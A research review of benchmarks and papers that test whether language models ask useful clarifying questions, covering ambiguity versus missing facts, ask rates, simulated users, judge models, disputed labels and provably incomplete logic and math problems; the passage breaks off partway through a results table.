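# Measuring Whether Language Models Ask Useful Clarifying Questions

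## What a clarifying question is and when it is useful

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks its user to get information it needs before answering or acting. People leave out details that seem obvious or that they don't realize are important. A model that proceeds without asking has to make an assumption, which may be harmless when booking dinner but dangerous when diagnosing a patient. Researchers have tested whether models ask clarifying questions, mostly in search, software and medicine, but the tests do not all define success the same way.

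*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 35-year-old with pain somewhere in the upper limb. The model is asked for the most likely diagnosis, but without more information it could only guess. It asks where the pain is worst, and the patient says the hand. It then asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, which would suggest Raynaud's, a disorder of the small blood vessels. The patient says no, so the model asks whether a finger clicks or catches painfully as it bends or straightens. The patient says yes, and the model diagnoses trigger finger, a condition in which a tendon snags in its sheath. If the patient had named the forearm, the decision tree behind the example would have led to a question about reddened skin instead.

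### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous when it has several possible readings, each with its own answer. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example "Who won the US Open?" A user who means the women's singles wants the answer Coco Gauff, but a model that assumes the men's singles will answer Novak Djokovic. A request is underspecified when it lacks a fact needed to determine the right answer or action. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses a school problem as an example: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? The question is clear, but answering it (y = x − 1) requires knowing x, the number of eggs she started with.

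Li and colleagues place ambiguity and underspecification at different stages of handling a request. A solver first interprets the request as a problem and then solves it. An ambiguous request can be interpreted as several different problems, whereas an underspecified one leads to a single problem that the solver cannot finish. A request can be both ambiguous and underspecified.

The distinction affects how a test is built. For Janet's eggs, the one right question is how many she started with, and a program can check whether the model asked it. For the US Open, the test builder has to decide which event the imaginary user had in mind. The model could also reasonably give the winner of each event instead of asking, whereas listing possible answers wouldn't help with Janet's eggs.

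Huang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is also easier to detect, because the competing readings are present in the request, while a missing fact leaves no trace and a model can silently assume a value for it. Their point about missing facts is persuasive, but their claim about ambiguity looks too strong. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) examined real Google queries and found that many ambiguities became apparent only after searching Wikipedia. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out seems clear until one learns that it premiered on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. The field also uses these terms loosely. Despite its name, *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests coding agents on software requests with missing details.

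### Four abilities inside one conversation

In the hand-pain case, the model had to notice that the opening request was not enough for a diagnosis, choose what to ask, stop once it had enough information, and use the answers to name the condition. A model can do some of these well and fail at others. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Li and colleagues found models that could solve a complete puzzle but had trouble identifying the missing fact in an incomplete one. Huang and colleagues observed that models often stop asking and answer before they have the information they need. They also compared how well models use answers by giving several models the same finished dialogue and asking each to name the hidden object; some did so much more reliably than others.

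Zhang and Choi divide the task differently, into three steps: deciding whether to clarify or respond, asking the question, and responding using the answer. Their setup has a single round of clarification, so the model never has to decide when to stop asking. They also supply the question and its answer, which lets them study the decision to ask separately from how well the model words a question.

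Many tests report only whether the final answer was right, which depends on all four abilities but also a good deal on prior knowledge and luck. Huang and colleagues showed how much prior knowledge and luck can contribute by giving a mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, three sets of medical multiple-choice cases without letting it ask questions. With only the opening description of each patient, it chose correctly in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the set. With the complete description, it reached 86% to 91%. A model that never asks questions can therefore score at least two thirds as high as one that has all the information. When the final answer is wrong, the model may have missed the gap, asked about something irrelevant, stopped a question too soon, or gathered every necessary fact and then reasoned badly. Huang and colleagues therefore also record final sufficiency, which is whether the facts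 gathered by the end determine the answer, whatever answer the model then gives.

### What makes a question useful

A clarifying question is useful when the user can answer it, the answer would change what the model does, and the expected benefit outweighs the interruption. By this standard, many gaps in a request are not worth asking about.

The requirement that the user be able to answer rules out more questions than one might expect. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied the questions that models ask about incomplete software bug reports. A programmer may want to know the answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?", but the typical person reporting a bug has no idea. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the reply may contain nothing useful. Asking which web address appears in the error message is easier on the user,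 who only has to look at the screen, though the address may not help.

Whether a clarifying question is useful depends on what the model would do differently once it had the answer. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, called a good question "one whose expected answer will be useful", and a question can be informative without being useful in this sense. Asking whether Janet's eggs were brown or white would give the model information but would not change the count. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, raise this objection to methods that pick the question that removes the most uncertainty, because that uncertainty may be irrelevant to the task. Zhang and Choi note that an answer can also change nothing because the model lacks the knowledge to act on it. A model that does not know who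 won the women's singles gains little from learning that the user meant the women's singles.

The benefit can also come later. The answer "the hand" determined which question was worth asking next, even though it did not identify the patient's condition. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues more generally that a question of low immediate value may be worth asking because of the later questions it makes possible, so judging each question in isolation will undervalue some good ones.

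The same paper traces the idea of weighing the burden of a question to Eric Horvitz's design principles for software assistants, which recommend using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties about a user's goals while considering the burden it adds. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the effort of reading and answering a question, as well as the harm to the user of a wrong action. Their assistant asks only if the expected result of asking, after subtracting these burdens, is better than the expected result of acting at once. Asking first therefore often gains nothing when the user can easily correct a wrong attempt. A question is also less useful when one reading is much more likely than the others. Zhang and Choi note that hardly anyone who says "She's from Boston" means Boston, Georgia, so a model that checks wastes the user's time. They recommend that a model ask more freely when the stakes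 are high and less when the matter is urgent, but these recommendations conflict in an urgent medical case.

A model over-asks when it asks a question whose answer would not change anything that matters, and under-asks when it fails to ask one whose answer would. The ask rate, the share of cases in which a model asks at least one clarifying question, does not distinguish good behaviour from either fault. A model that asks in every case has an ask rate of 100%, even if many of those cases need no question. The ask rate becomes informative when a tester compares it between cases that need a question and cases that do not.

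User satisfaction is also a doubtful guide. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant helped 180 people with everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Even when a question is relevant and easy to answer, the exchange around it can leave the user less alert to mistakes.

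### Stand-in users and three scores

Conversations with real people are slow and expensive, so most tests replace the user with a program. This simulated user, or simulated patient in medical tests, is usually a language model that has the hidden facts and answers the tested model's questions. In *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), the simulated patient has the whole patient record, while the tested model starts with only the patient's age, gender and main complaint.

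Researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's questions or answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each question with two versions of a bug report, one complete and one with details removed. The judge marked a question answerable if only the complete report contained the information, redundant if the shortened report already contained it, and unanswerable if the complete report lacked it. The complete report is only a proxy for what a user knows, as they acknowledge, since a real user may know more or less. Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 also played the user and wrote some of the questions, so one model's standard for a reasonable question shaped every part of the exchange.

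Testers compare three scores to interpret the outcome of such a conversation. For example, in a case from MediQ, a 40-year-old woman has difficulty falling asleep, little appetite and no energy, and the model must choose the best treatment from two sedatives and two antidepressants. Her full record adds that she has become irritable and hopeless, concentrates poorly, has lost 8.8 pounds and drinks a glass of wine instead of eating. These details help distinguish depression from a sleep problem.

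The full-information score is a model's accuracy when it has every relevant fact at the start. The starting-information score is its accuracy when it must answer from the incomplete opening without asking questions. The interactive score is its accuracy when it starts with the same incomplete opening but may ask for more. On the hardest of the three exam sets that Huang and colleagues tried, the starting-information score was 58% and the full-information score was 86%, so good questions could have raised accuracy by about 28 percentage points. A model with a hypothetical interactive score of 72% would have achieved half of that gain.

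The interactive score does not always lie between the other two. When Li, Balachandran and colleagues prompted 2024 models to ask questions, accuracy was 11.3% lower than when the models answered from the same opening information without asking any. Readers need the starting-information score to see that the questions did harm. Results were better in software. Ambig-SWE makes the same comparison, calling the three conditions Hidden, Interaction and Full. Every model it tested did significantly better with interaction than without, but significantly worse than with the full request. Guessing is also less likely to succeed in software tasks than in a multiple-choice exam. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that removing details from bug reports cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%.

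### Origins

Medical schools tested people on this skill long before anyone tested machines on it. According to *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* (Flanagan and Cummings, 2023), Howard Barrows introduced "programmed patients" in 1963. These were people trained to present a patient's case so that students could practise and be assessed without risk to real patients. By 1975, Scottish medical students were taking a history from a doctor who played an asthmatic nurse from a written brief and could also score their questioning. The early datasets for machines came mostly from search. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) presented Qulac, which covers 198 search topics and 762 "facets", the different things people might want when they type the same word, such as "dinosaur". Crowd workers wrote over 10,000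 question-and-answer pairs, and a single ideally chosen question raised the relevance of the top search result by more than 170%. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) described ClariQ, which added unambiguous topics to Qulac, rated each request from 1 to 4 for how much it needed clarification, and made when to ask and what to ask separate tasks. AmbigQA appeared the same year with 14,042 questions, and over half of those in its evaluation portions were ambiguous. Its task, however, was to list every reading of a question with its answer, which Min and colleagues offered as a way to spare users a longer exchange. Later researchers used AmbigQA to test clarifying questions. Zhang and Choi drew on it to study when to clarify, and *Knowing but Not Showing* uses 575 of its ambiguous questions, which break down into 2,460 more specific ones.

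## Testing whether a model asks when it should

The most basic test checks only whether the model asks a clarifying question. The tester collects ambiguous and clear requests, sends each to the model, and lets it reply freely. A person or a judge model labels every reply as an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. The tester then compares how often the model asks a clarifying question when the request is ambiguous with how often it asks one when the request is clear.

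The table below shows why the test needs the clear requests. It uses the 1,000 AmbigQA questions from *Knowing but Not Showing*, of which 575 are ambiguous and 425 are clear. Recall is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model asks for clarification. Precision is the share of the model's clarifying questions that respond to an ambiguous question. The first three models are invented, and the counts for the two Claude models follow from their published percentages.

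| Model | Asks on 575 ambiguous | Asks on 425 clear | Recall | Precision | Gap in ask rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 575 | 425 | 100% | 58% | 0 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |
| Asks selectively | 460 | 34 | 80% | 93% | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 1 | 2% | 93% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28 | 23 | 5% | 55% | −0.5 |

A model that always asks has perfect recall, and its precision is 58% only because 58% of the questions in the set are ambiguous. Its F1, a common score that combines recall and precision, is a respectable 0.73. But it asks equally often on ambiguous and clear questions, so it has detected no ambiguity, and its users would have to answer 425 needless questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asks about twice as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ambiguous questions, but Haiku asks slightly more often on the clear questions than on the ambiguous ones.

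Ideally, a test pairs each ambiguous request with a clear one that differs only by including the missing detail. Otherwise a model may tell them apart by topic or wording. AmbigQA pairs each ambiguous question with rewrites that each allow only one interpretation. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of software agents, likewise pairs each case that calls for a question with a variant in which the agent should act without asking.

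Judging whether a reply asks for clarification is fairly easy. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), which concerns questions about images, two people independently labelled 100 replies and agreed on 97. Deciding which requests are ambiguous is much harder.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family on the 1,000 questions. In one setting, the models were just asked the questions. In another, they judged whether each question was ambiguous, using a prompt that defined the term. For the third part of the study, GPT-5-nano classified each response from the first setting as an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. The researchers ran every part with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

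When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models labeled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled 55% correctly and GPT-4 only 15%. When the same models were answering questions instead of judging them, they asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of the ambiguous ones. Retrieved passages lowered the higher rates, from 4.9% to 2.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The passages also raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%. Su and Cardie suspect that models take the presence of a passage as a sign that the question is answerable, instead of searching the passage for another interpretation of the question.

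The paper concludes that models recognise ambiguity better than their behaviour shows, and attributes this to training that rewards direct answers. But the models recognise ambiguity less reliably than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions, but also 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% and 68%, which is close to guessing. GPT-4.1 called about half of the rewrites ambiguous, though each was written to have a single reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two kinds best, flagging 55% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones. It asked about only 2% of the ambiguous questions, however, so there is still a real gap between judgement and behaviour.

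The judge model's labels were also inconsistent. According to these labels, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused, and asked a question on 0.3%. Under the judge's definitions, at least 99.2% of the replies should therefore have been labeled pure answers, but only 91.7% were. Even if all the unexplained replies contained a question, GPT-4.1's ask rate would be under 8%, so the main finding holds. But such labels are too unreliable for comparing two models a few percentage points apart.

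### Newer models and the effect of the prompt

All ten of those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two models released in 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AmbigQA and on two sets of ambiguous requests for database queries and charts. Each conversation had an intended reading hidden from the model, and a simulated user corrected the model whenever it assumed a different one. The prompt did not say that the requests were ambiguous. Both models tended to answer at once, usually with the most prominent reading, such as the American version of a show instead of the British one. On AmbigQA they made 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation. Dutta and colleagues do not report an ask rate, so their results can't be compared with the 0.2% to 4.9% above, but these newer models clearly still tend to answer first.

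The AmbigQA prompt explained how to format a clarifying question and gave an example, so the models were allowed to ask. A second prompt had GPT-5.4 consider whether it needed a follow-up question, but this changed little. A third prompt stated that the requests would be ambiguous and instructed the model always to clarify and never to assume. Wrong assumptions on AmbigQA then fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns. The model now asked 1.8 questions per conversation that it had already asked or that the user had already settled.

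Other tests present models with a choice between asking and answering, and models then ask readily. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models ambiguous questions and let them ask up to five times before answering. The examples in their prompts label each reply "ASK" or "ANSWER". Thirteen of the sixteen model settings, most of them with models from 2026, averaged between 0.96 and 1.63 questions per conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.4 and found the user's intended reading 84% of the time. K2-V2 almost never asked, while the related K2-Think V2 asked about four times per conversation. Every request in this set was ambiguous, so the averages do not show how often the same models would ask when a request was clear.

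Two research groups tested GPT-4.1, which allows a more direct comparison. Su and Cardie had it answer ambiguous questions, and it asked for clarification on 0.3% of them. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where the task was to choose between asking and answering, it asked on 78% of opening requests. The two sets contain different requests, and the second includes glaring cases such as "Help me write a report", but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. An ask rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. To measure what a model does by default, testers have to leave any mention of asking out of the prompt. Offering the choice instead tests whether the model can tell when a question is needed.

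### Asking again after the first reply

An early test of this choice was CLAMBER (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a set of about 12,000 requests. Its taxonomy has eight categories in three groups. The linguistic group covers words and sentences with several meanings. The epistemic group covers requests that contradict themselves or mention things outside the model's knowledge. The last group, which CLAMBER calls aleatoric, covers missing details about who, when, where or what, and so corresponds to underspecification. The models of the time were poor at spotting these problems. According to the summary in *AgentAbstain*, they were also poor at writing clarifying questions even when they detected ambiguity.

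CLAMBER stops after one question. Luo and colleagues drew on it for ClarifyMT-Bench, which continues the conversation for two or three turns. They wrote or collected 1,020 ambiguous requests and gave each to six types of simulated user, for 6,120 dialogues. One type replies precisely, and another declines to clarify and urges the model to proceed. After either reply, the model should answer the original request. The other four types give vague, off-topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong replies, and the model should usually ask again.

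Luo and colleagues report that models consistently ask too little, and that their choices get worse as the dialogue goes on. This fits the smallest models well. Qwen-2.5-7B made the right choice on 87% of opening requests but on only 21% of third turns, because it tended to answer regardless of what the user had said. Some stronger models asked too much. After the user gave a precise reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 37% of the time. When the user declined to say more, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking about 85% of the time. The average score obscures this excessive asking because asking again is right for four of the six types of user. A model that always asked would score about 67%, higher than the 64% scored by OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

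The early commitment that Luo and colleagues describe also appears when nobody invites the model to ask. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. Performance also varied far more from one run to the next. The models filled the gaps with assumptions, attempted a full solution too soon, and then relied on that attempt even as later pieces contradicted it. Because the simulated user eventually volunteers every missing fact, a model could do well by waiting. The test therefore shows the harm of committing early but does not directly measure whether a model asks.

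### Choosing where to spend a few questions

Zhang and Choi tested the decision to ask in another way, by limiting how many questions a system could ask. The system ranks all the requests by how much it predicts clarification will help, and may ask about only a top fraction, such as 10%. The tester then measures how much accuracy improves. A system that would otherwise ask about every request gains no advantage, because it still has to choose. Their ranking method, Intent-Sim, has the model simulate different users' replies to a clarifying question, then measures how much the intentions in those replies vary. With questions allowed on 10% of requests, accuracy improved twice as much as it would have with requests chosen at random.

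Later results for Intent-Sim are disappointing. When Dutta and colleagues used it to decide when GPT-5.4 should ask on AmbigQA, the model made 0.86 wrong assumptions per conversation, compared with 0.81 with no method. On ClarifyMT-Bench, it cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 71% to 62% and raised that of Qwen-2.5-7B by less than two points. These tests turn Intent-Sim's ranking of requests into yes-or-no decisions by fixing a cut-off in advance, which the original test did not require. A method that ranks requests well can still do badly if the cut-off is wrong. A strong model may also keep simulating the same typical user, so that its simulated users vary little where real users would vary a lot.

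### Disputed labels

All these scores depend on someone's judgment of which requests are ambiguous. For the evaluation portions of AmbigQA, Min and colleagues had two crowd workers separately search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question, and a third reviewed their work. The first two workers' lists often differed, with an agreement score of only 61 out of 100. The reviewed lists agreed much better with the researchers' own, at 89. Still, a question labeled "clear" may have a second reading that nobody found.

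The opposite error, labeling a clear question as ambiguous, is also common. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" AmbigQA labels this ambiguous because one could also ask about the first woman to land one, but that is a different question. Another item labeled ambiguous asks when and where the Winter Olympics began, which is a request for two facts.

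Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, relabelled 1,679 AmbigQA questions under a stricter rule that counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict, so that no single interpretation makes them all true. Asking for the capital of Georgia is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia the user means. Asking where the oldest bristlecone pine stands is clear because answers naming the peak, the state and the United States can all be true at once. Under this rule, 206 of the 605 questions previously labelled ambiguous became clear, and 15 clear ones became ambiguous. CLAMBER's categories would treat "How should I organize my desk?" as missing details, but Lee and colleagues consider it a clear question with many good answers.

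If a third of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions were really clear, their main result would hardly change. Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku had asked all 28 of its clarifying questions in response to the truly ambiguous ones, its ask rate on those would rise only to about 7%. The labels matter more for models that ask often, because a wrong label then makes a good decision count as a mistake. Most labelling problems come from borderline requests. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two annotators disagreed on only 4 of 80 requests, all from the 20 that the researchers had picked as clear but hard.

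One remedy is to drop doubtful cases. Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity a reader can see without looking anything up. They kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", since several forts have that name, and dropped "What is Neymar known for?", since almost everyone means the footballer. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier because it removes requests with an unexpected second meaning.

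Tang and colleagues propose a more radical change, labeling each question separately for each model. The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has at least two answers, because Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. Under their proposal, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer without asking, because it doesn't know of a second answer. Lee and colleagues object that such labels shift with every new model. Another problem is that a user who meant the 1967 film would still get the wrong name, even though the model would be scored as right to answer. The labels can help a developer find out why a particular model fails to ask, but they are less suitable for comparing models, because a model could improve its score by knowing less.

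### Answering under a stated assumption

A low ask rate is not always a fault. Asked who won the US Open, a model could reply, "Assuming you mean the women's singles, Coco Gauff." The user gets an answer immediately and can see which assumption to correct. The judge in *Knowing but Not Showing* had no label for such a reply and would have counted it as a plain answer, the same as a guess that left the assumption unstated. Su and Cardie's figures therefore show that models rarely ask, but not how often they answer without stating their assumptions.

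The experiment with GPT-5.4 offers some support for this defence. The AmbigQA prompt told the model to state its assumptions, and the simulated user corrected the wrong ones. The model was then right 63% of the time, compared with 60% when told to clarify everything first, in conversations more than twice as long. For charts, however, asking first added only half a turn, and the share of conversations with neither wrong assumptions nor needless questions rose from 20% to 30%. In all three sets of requests, GPT-5.4 did best on this measure when the prompt told it to ask only about genuine ambiguities, raise them all in one message and accept the user's reply as final.

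However, the simulated user always noticed a wrong assumption, and real people may not. Someone who wants to know who voiced the snake cannot tell from the name "Scarlett Johansson" that the model answered about the wrong film. The model therefore needs to state its assumption where the user will read it. Even that is not enough when the model acts on the request and the action is hard to undo.

A model can also list several readings of a question and answer each, as Min and colleagues intended for AmbigQA. Larger models are better at this. When Tang and colleagues asked models to list every plausible answer, the match with a carefully checked set of answers rose from 23 out of 100 for the small Qwen3-4B to 68 for GPT-5.5. Such a list would not have suited the patient with arm pain. The diagnosis depended on a chain of answers, so a complete reply would have needed a branch for every location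 and every symptom that might follow. The ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample averaged 4.3 rewrites each, which is already a lot to read for someone who wanted one fact.

Some replies answer and ask at the same time, for example by naming Coco Gauff and then checking whether the user meant the men's event. Su and Cardie's judge would count this reply as both an answer and a question, so the reply would raise the ask rate. For Dutta and colleagues' database and chart requests, any reply that contains a formatted solution counts as an attempt, even if it also asks a question. ClarifyMT-Bench recognises only one action per turn. The same reply could therefore count as asking in one test and as guessing in another. Testers can avoid this by using separate labels for mixed replies and for answers that state their assumption, and reporting how often each occurs on ambiguous and on clear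 requests.

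## Testing whether a model asks for the right fact

The disputes over AmbigQA arise because people have to judge whether a question is ambiguous. A test builder can avoid that judgement by starting from a complete problem with explicit rules and hiding part of it. A program can then prove which hidden facts the answer depends on and check whether the model asks for them.

### Building a problem with a provable gap

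Li and colleagues treat each QuestBench item as a constraint satisfaction problem with five parts: variables, the values each variable may take, rules connecting the variables, the values already known, and a target variable to work out. In the problem about Janet's eggs, the variables are the eggs she started with (x₀), the eggs she ate (x₁) and the eggs she has now (y). Their values are whole numbers, the only rule is y = x₀ − x₁, the known value is x₁ = 1, and the target is y.

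Janet may have started with 5 eggs and have 4 now, or started with 12 and have 11. Both assignments of values obey the rule and fit the known value. The target, y, counts as known only if every such assignment gives it the same value, so this problem is underspecified. Learning x₀ would determine y whatever its value, so {x₀} is a sufficient set.

Let Ω be the set of all assignments that obey the rules and fit the known values, and let Y(ω) be the target's value in assignment ω. A set S of unknown variables is sufficient if any two assignments in Ω that agree on every variable in S also agree on Y. The size of the smallest sufficient set, k, measures how much information the problem lacks, and it equals 1 in the problem about Janet's eggs.

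Huang and colleagues illustrate a larger gap with an animal-guessing game. The player knows that the animal can swim, so it must be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. The player may ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. The table below assumes that the shark lays eggs, as some species do.

| Hidden animal | Gills? | Lays eggs? | Feathers? | Facts that identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
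| Shark | yes | yes | no | gills |
| Dolphin | no | no | no | eggs |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes | feathers |
| Turtle | no | yes | no | all three |

No two of these facts separate all four animals. Without the question about feathers, for example, the penguin and the turtle look the same. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains all three facts, and k = 3. But if the hidden animal is the shark, a single "yes" to gills identifies it. The turtle takes three questions because the player has to rule out each of the other animals separately. Huang and colleagues name the penguin as the animal that needs three questions, but a "yes" to feathers is enough to identify it.

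A good player may also need fewer than k questions whatever the animal is. Many sharks bear live young, and if the shark in the game does, asking about eggs first splits the animals into two pairs. The player then asks about gills if the answer was no, or feathers if it was yes, and the second answer always identifies the animal. The smallest sufficient set still has three facts, because the second question depends on the first answer.

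To build an item with a gap of size k, the tester hides k facts from a complete problem and has a program check the result. The remaining facts must not determine the target, every possible combination of the hidden values must determine it, and no smaller set of facts may be enough to determine it. For example, if two switches control a staircase lamp, knowing the position of one doesn't reveal whether the lamp is on, but knowing both does. QuestBench's method searches for pairs of cases that differ in one fact, so it would miss gaps of this kind, and Huang and colleagues had to design a different search for larger k. Their program also discards combinations of values that the rules forbid, because excluding them can show that a seemingly necessary fact is redundant.

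### One missing fact

QuestBench has four types of task, and each task is missing at most one fact. The logic tasks give rules about an imaginary person named Alice. An example from Huang and colleagues includes the rules that Alice is jittery if she is smart, pleasant if she is both jittery and worried, and worried if she is pleasant. Suppose these are the only rules, Alice is smart, and the user wants to know whether she is pleasant. She must be jittery, so she is pleasant if and only if she is worried. The model should therefore ask whether she is worried.

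In the planning tasks, the model sees part of an arrangement of toy blocks and must find the shortest series of moves to a goal. Some of these tasks require one more observation, while others need no question because the same moves work however the unseen blocks are arranged. The last two task types use school math problems, one written in words and the other as equations. Li and colleagues had people translate word problems into equations, used a program to confirm that the equations gave the right answer, and then removed a value needed for the solution.

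The model chooses its question from a list. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 98% of the equation problems and 91% of the word problems, and most of the larger models scored above 80% on school mathematics. The best scores on the other tasks were much lower, at 49.9% on logic, by o1-preview, and 47.3% on planning, by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Longer lists explain some of this difference, since the logic and planning tasks offered about 40 options on average and the mathematics tasks fewer than four. But a conventional program using a simple search, which worked up to ten steps from the target, found a correct question in 99.8% of the logic tasks and 93.9% of the planning tasks.

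Li and colleagues then restored the missing facts and asked the models to solve the completed problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems, yet it had picked the right question for only 37% of them. In planning, the models chose questions better for problems they could solve. Counting only those problems raised GPT-4o's score by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Weak reasoning therefore explains part of the failure to pick the right question in planning, but almost none of it in logic.

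This gap between solving and asking is partly understandable, because solving the completed problem requires working through only one case. To check whether a question about Alice would settle the matter, a model has to work out what follows from a yes and from a no, and it may have to repeat this for dozens of attributes.

Models also had trouble noticing that a fact was missing. In another experiment, they could reply "not sure" instead of solving a problem. About 42% of the planning problems lacked a necessary fact, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave that reply on fewer than 5% of them when prompted without examples or step-by-step reasoning.

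These experiments ran from June 2024 to March 2025, so the models tested are now old. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses the items to compare people with reasoning models. The closest newer scores come from Huang and colleagues, who extended QuestBench's logic tasks. They told models that one fact was missing and asked them to name it. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 78% of cases, GPT-5 in 59% and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B in 33%. These figures are not directly comparable with QuestBench's, because the researchers accepted only one designated fact and barred the model from asking about others that would also have worked. But gpt-oss-120B solved all of the same problems once it had the fact, so the gap between solving and asking persists. School mathematics, by contrast, is now nearly solved. GPT-5-mini obtained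 every fact it needed in at least 99.8% of those problems, even when four were missing.

Choosing from a list also means the model doesn't have to word a question itself. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) uses 2,310 generated math problems that each lack exactly one fact, which the model must request in its own words. In one type of problem, the model sees a rule for a sequence and the first value, a(0), but also needs a(1). It receives the value if it asks for a(1), but is refused if it asks for help solving the sequence. GPT-4o-mini judges whether each request matches the missing fact and replies to the model.

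Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained the missing fact most often, in 87% of problems, but solved only 49%. GPT-5.1 obtained it in 80% and solved 69%, while Google's Gemma 4 obtained it in 81% and solved 74%. Ranking the models by final answers would have hidden Gemini's strength at asking. In the published figures, almost no model solved a problem without first getting the fact, so lucky guesses did not inflate the scores. The request scores are less certain, because GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, obtained the fact in 79% of problems, about as often as GPT-5.1. Some failures may therefore come from the answerer refusing reasonable requests, which Al Bateh and Saab acknowledge can happen.

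### Several missing facts

One good question is enough when a single fact is missing, but when several are missing, the model also has to judge how much is missing and when it has enough. Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, released in August 2026, to test this. It has 5,251 problems in logic, school mathematics, gene regulation, clinical diagnosis and 20 Questions. Because 20 Questions has no fixed list of facts, k is not defined for it.

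Each school-mathematics problem has one version, but the other problems generally have several, for a total of 9,006 task instances. The versions of a problem share the same opening information but have different hidden answers. For example, a logic problem about whether Alice is pleasant has one version in which she is and one in which she isn't, so a model that always gives the answer that sounds more likely gets only one of them right. This removes the advantage that prior knowledge gives on medical exam cases, where one diagnosis is often much more likely from the start.

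The suite tests models with three protocols. In the first, the model reads a problem and estimates how many facts are missing. In the second, it names a smallest sufficient set of facts, with or without being told k. In the third, it asks for facts in a conversation and decides after each reply whether to ask again or answer.

On average, models misclassified only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems as complete, but they were much worse at estimating how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 26% with three. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. The answer choices do not explain this bias, because they included two numbers below the correct one and two above it.

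Naming the facts was even harder. When models could choose up to four, none named exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with k = 2 or more than 20% with k = 3. Telling them k helped only a little. Exact matching is strict because it also counts unnecessary questions as errors. With one fact missing, GPT-5 named only that fact in 31% of problems but included it in its list in 65%, so many of its errors came from asking for too much.

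### Final sufficiency and lucky answers

A program measures final sufficiency in these conversations by checking whether the rules, the opening facts and everything the model has learned still allow more than one answer. The table shows some of Huang and colleagues' results for logic problems with three missing facts. The last column gives the share of all conversations in which the model kept asking questions after it had enough information.

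| Model | Average questions | Final sufficiency | Correct answers | Kept asking too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 96% | 97% | 82% |
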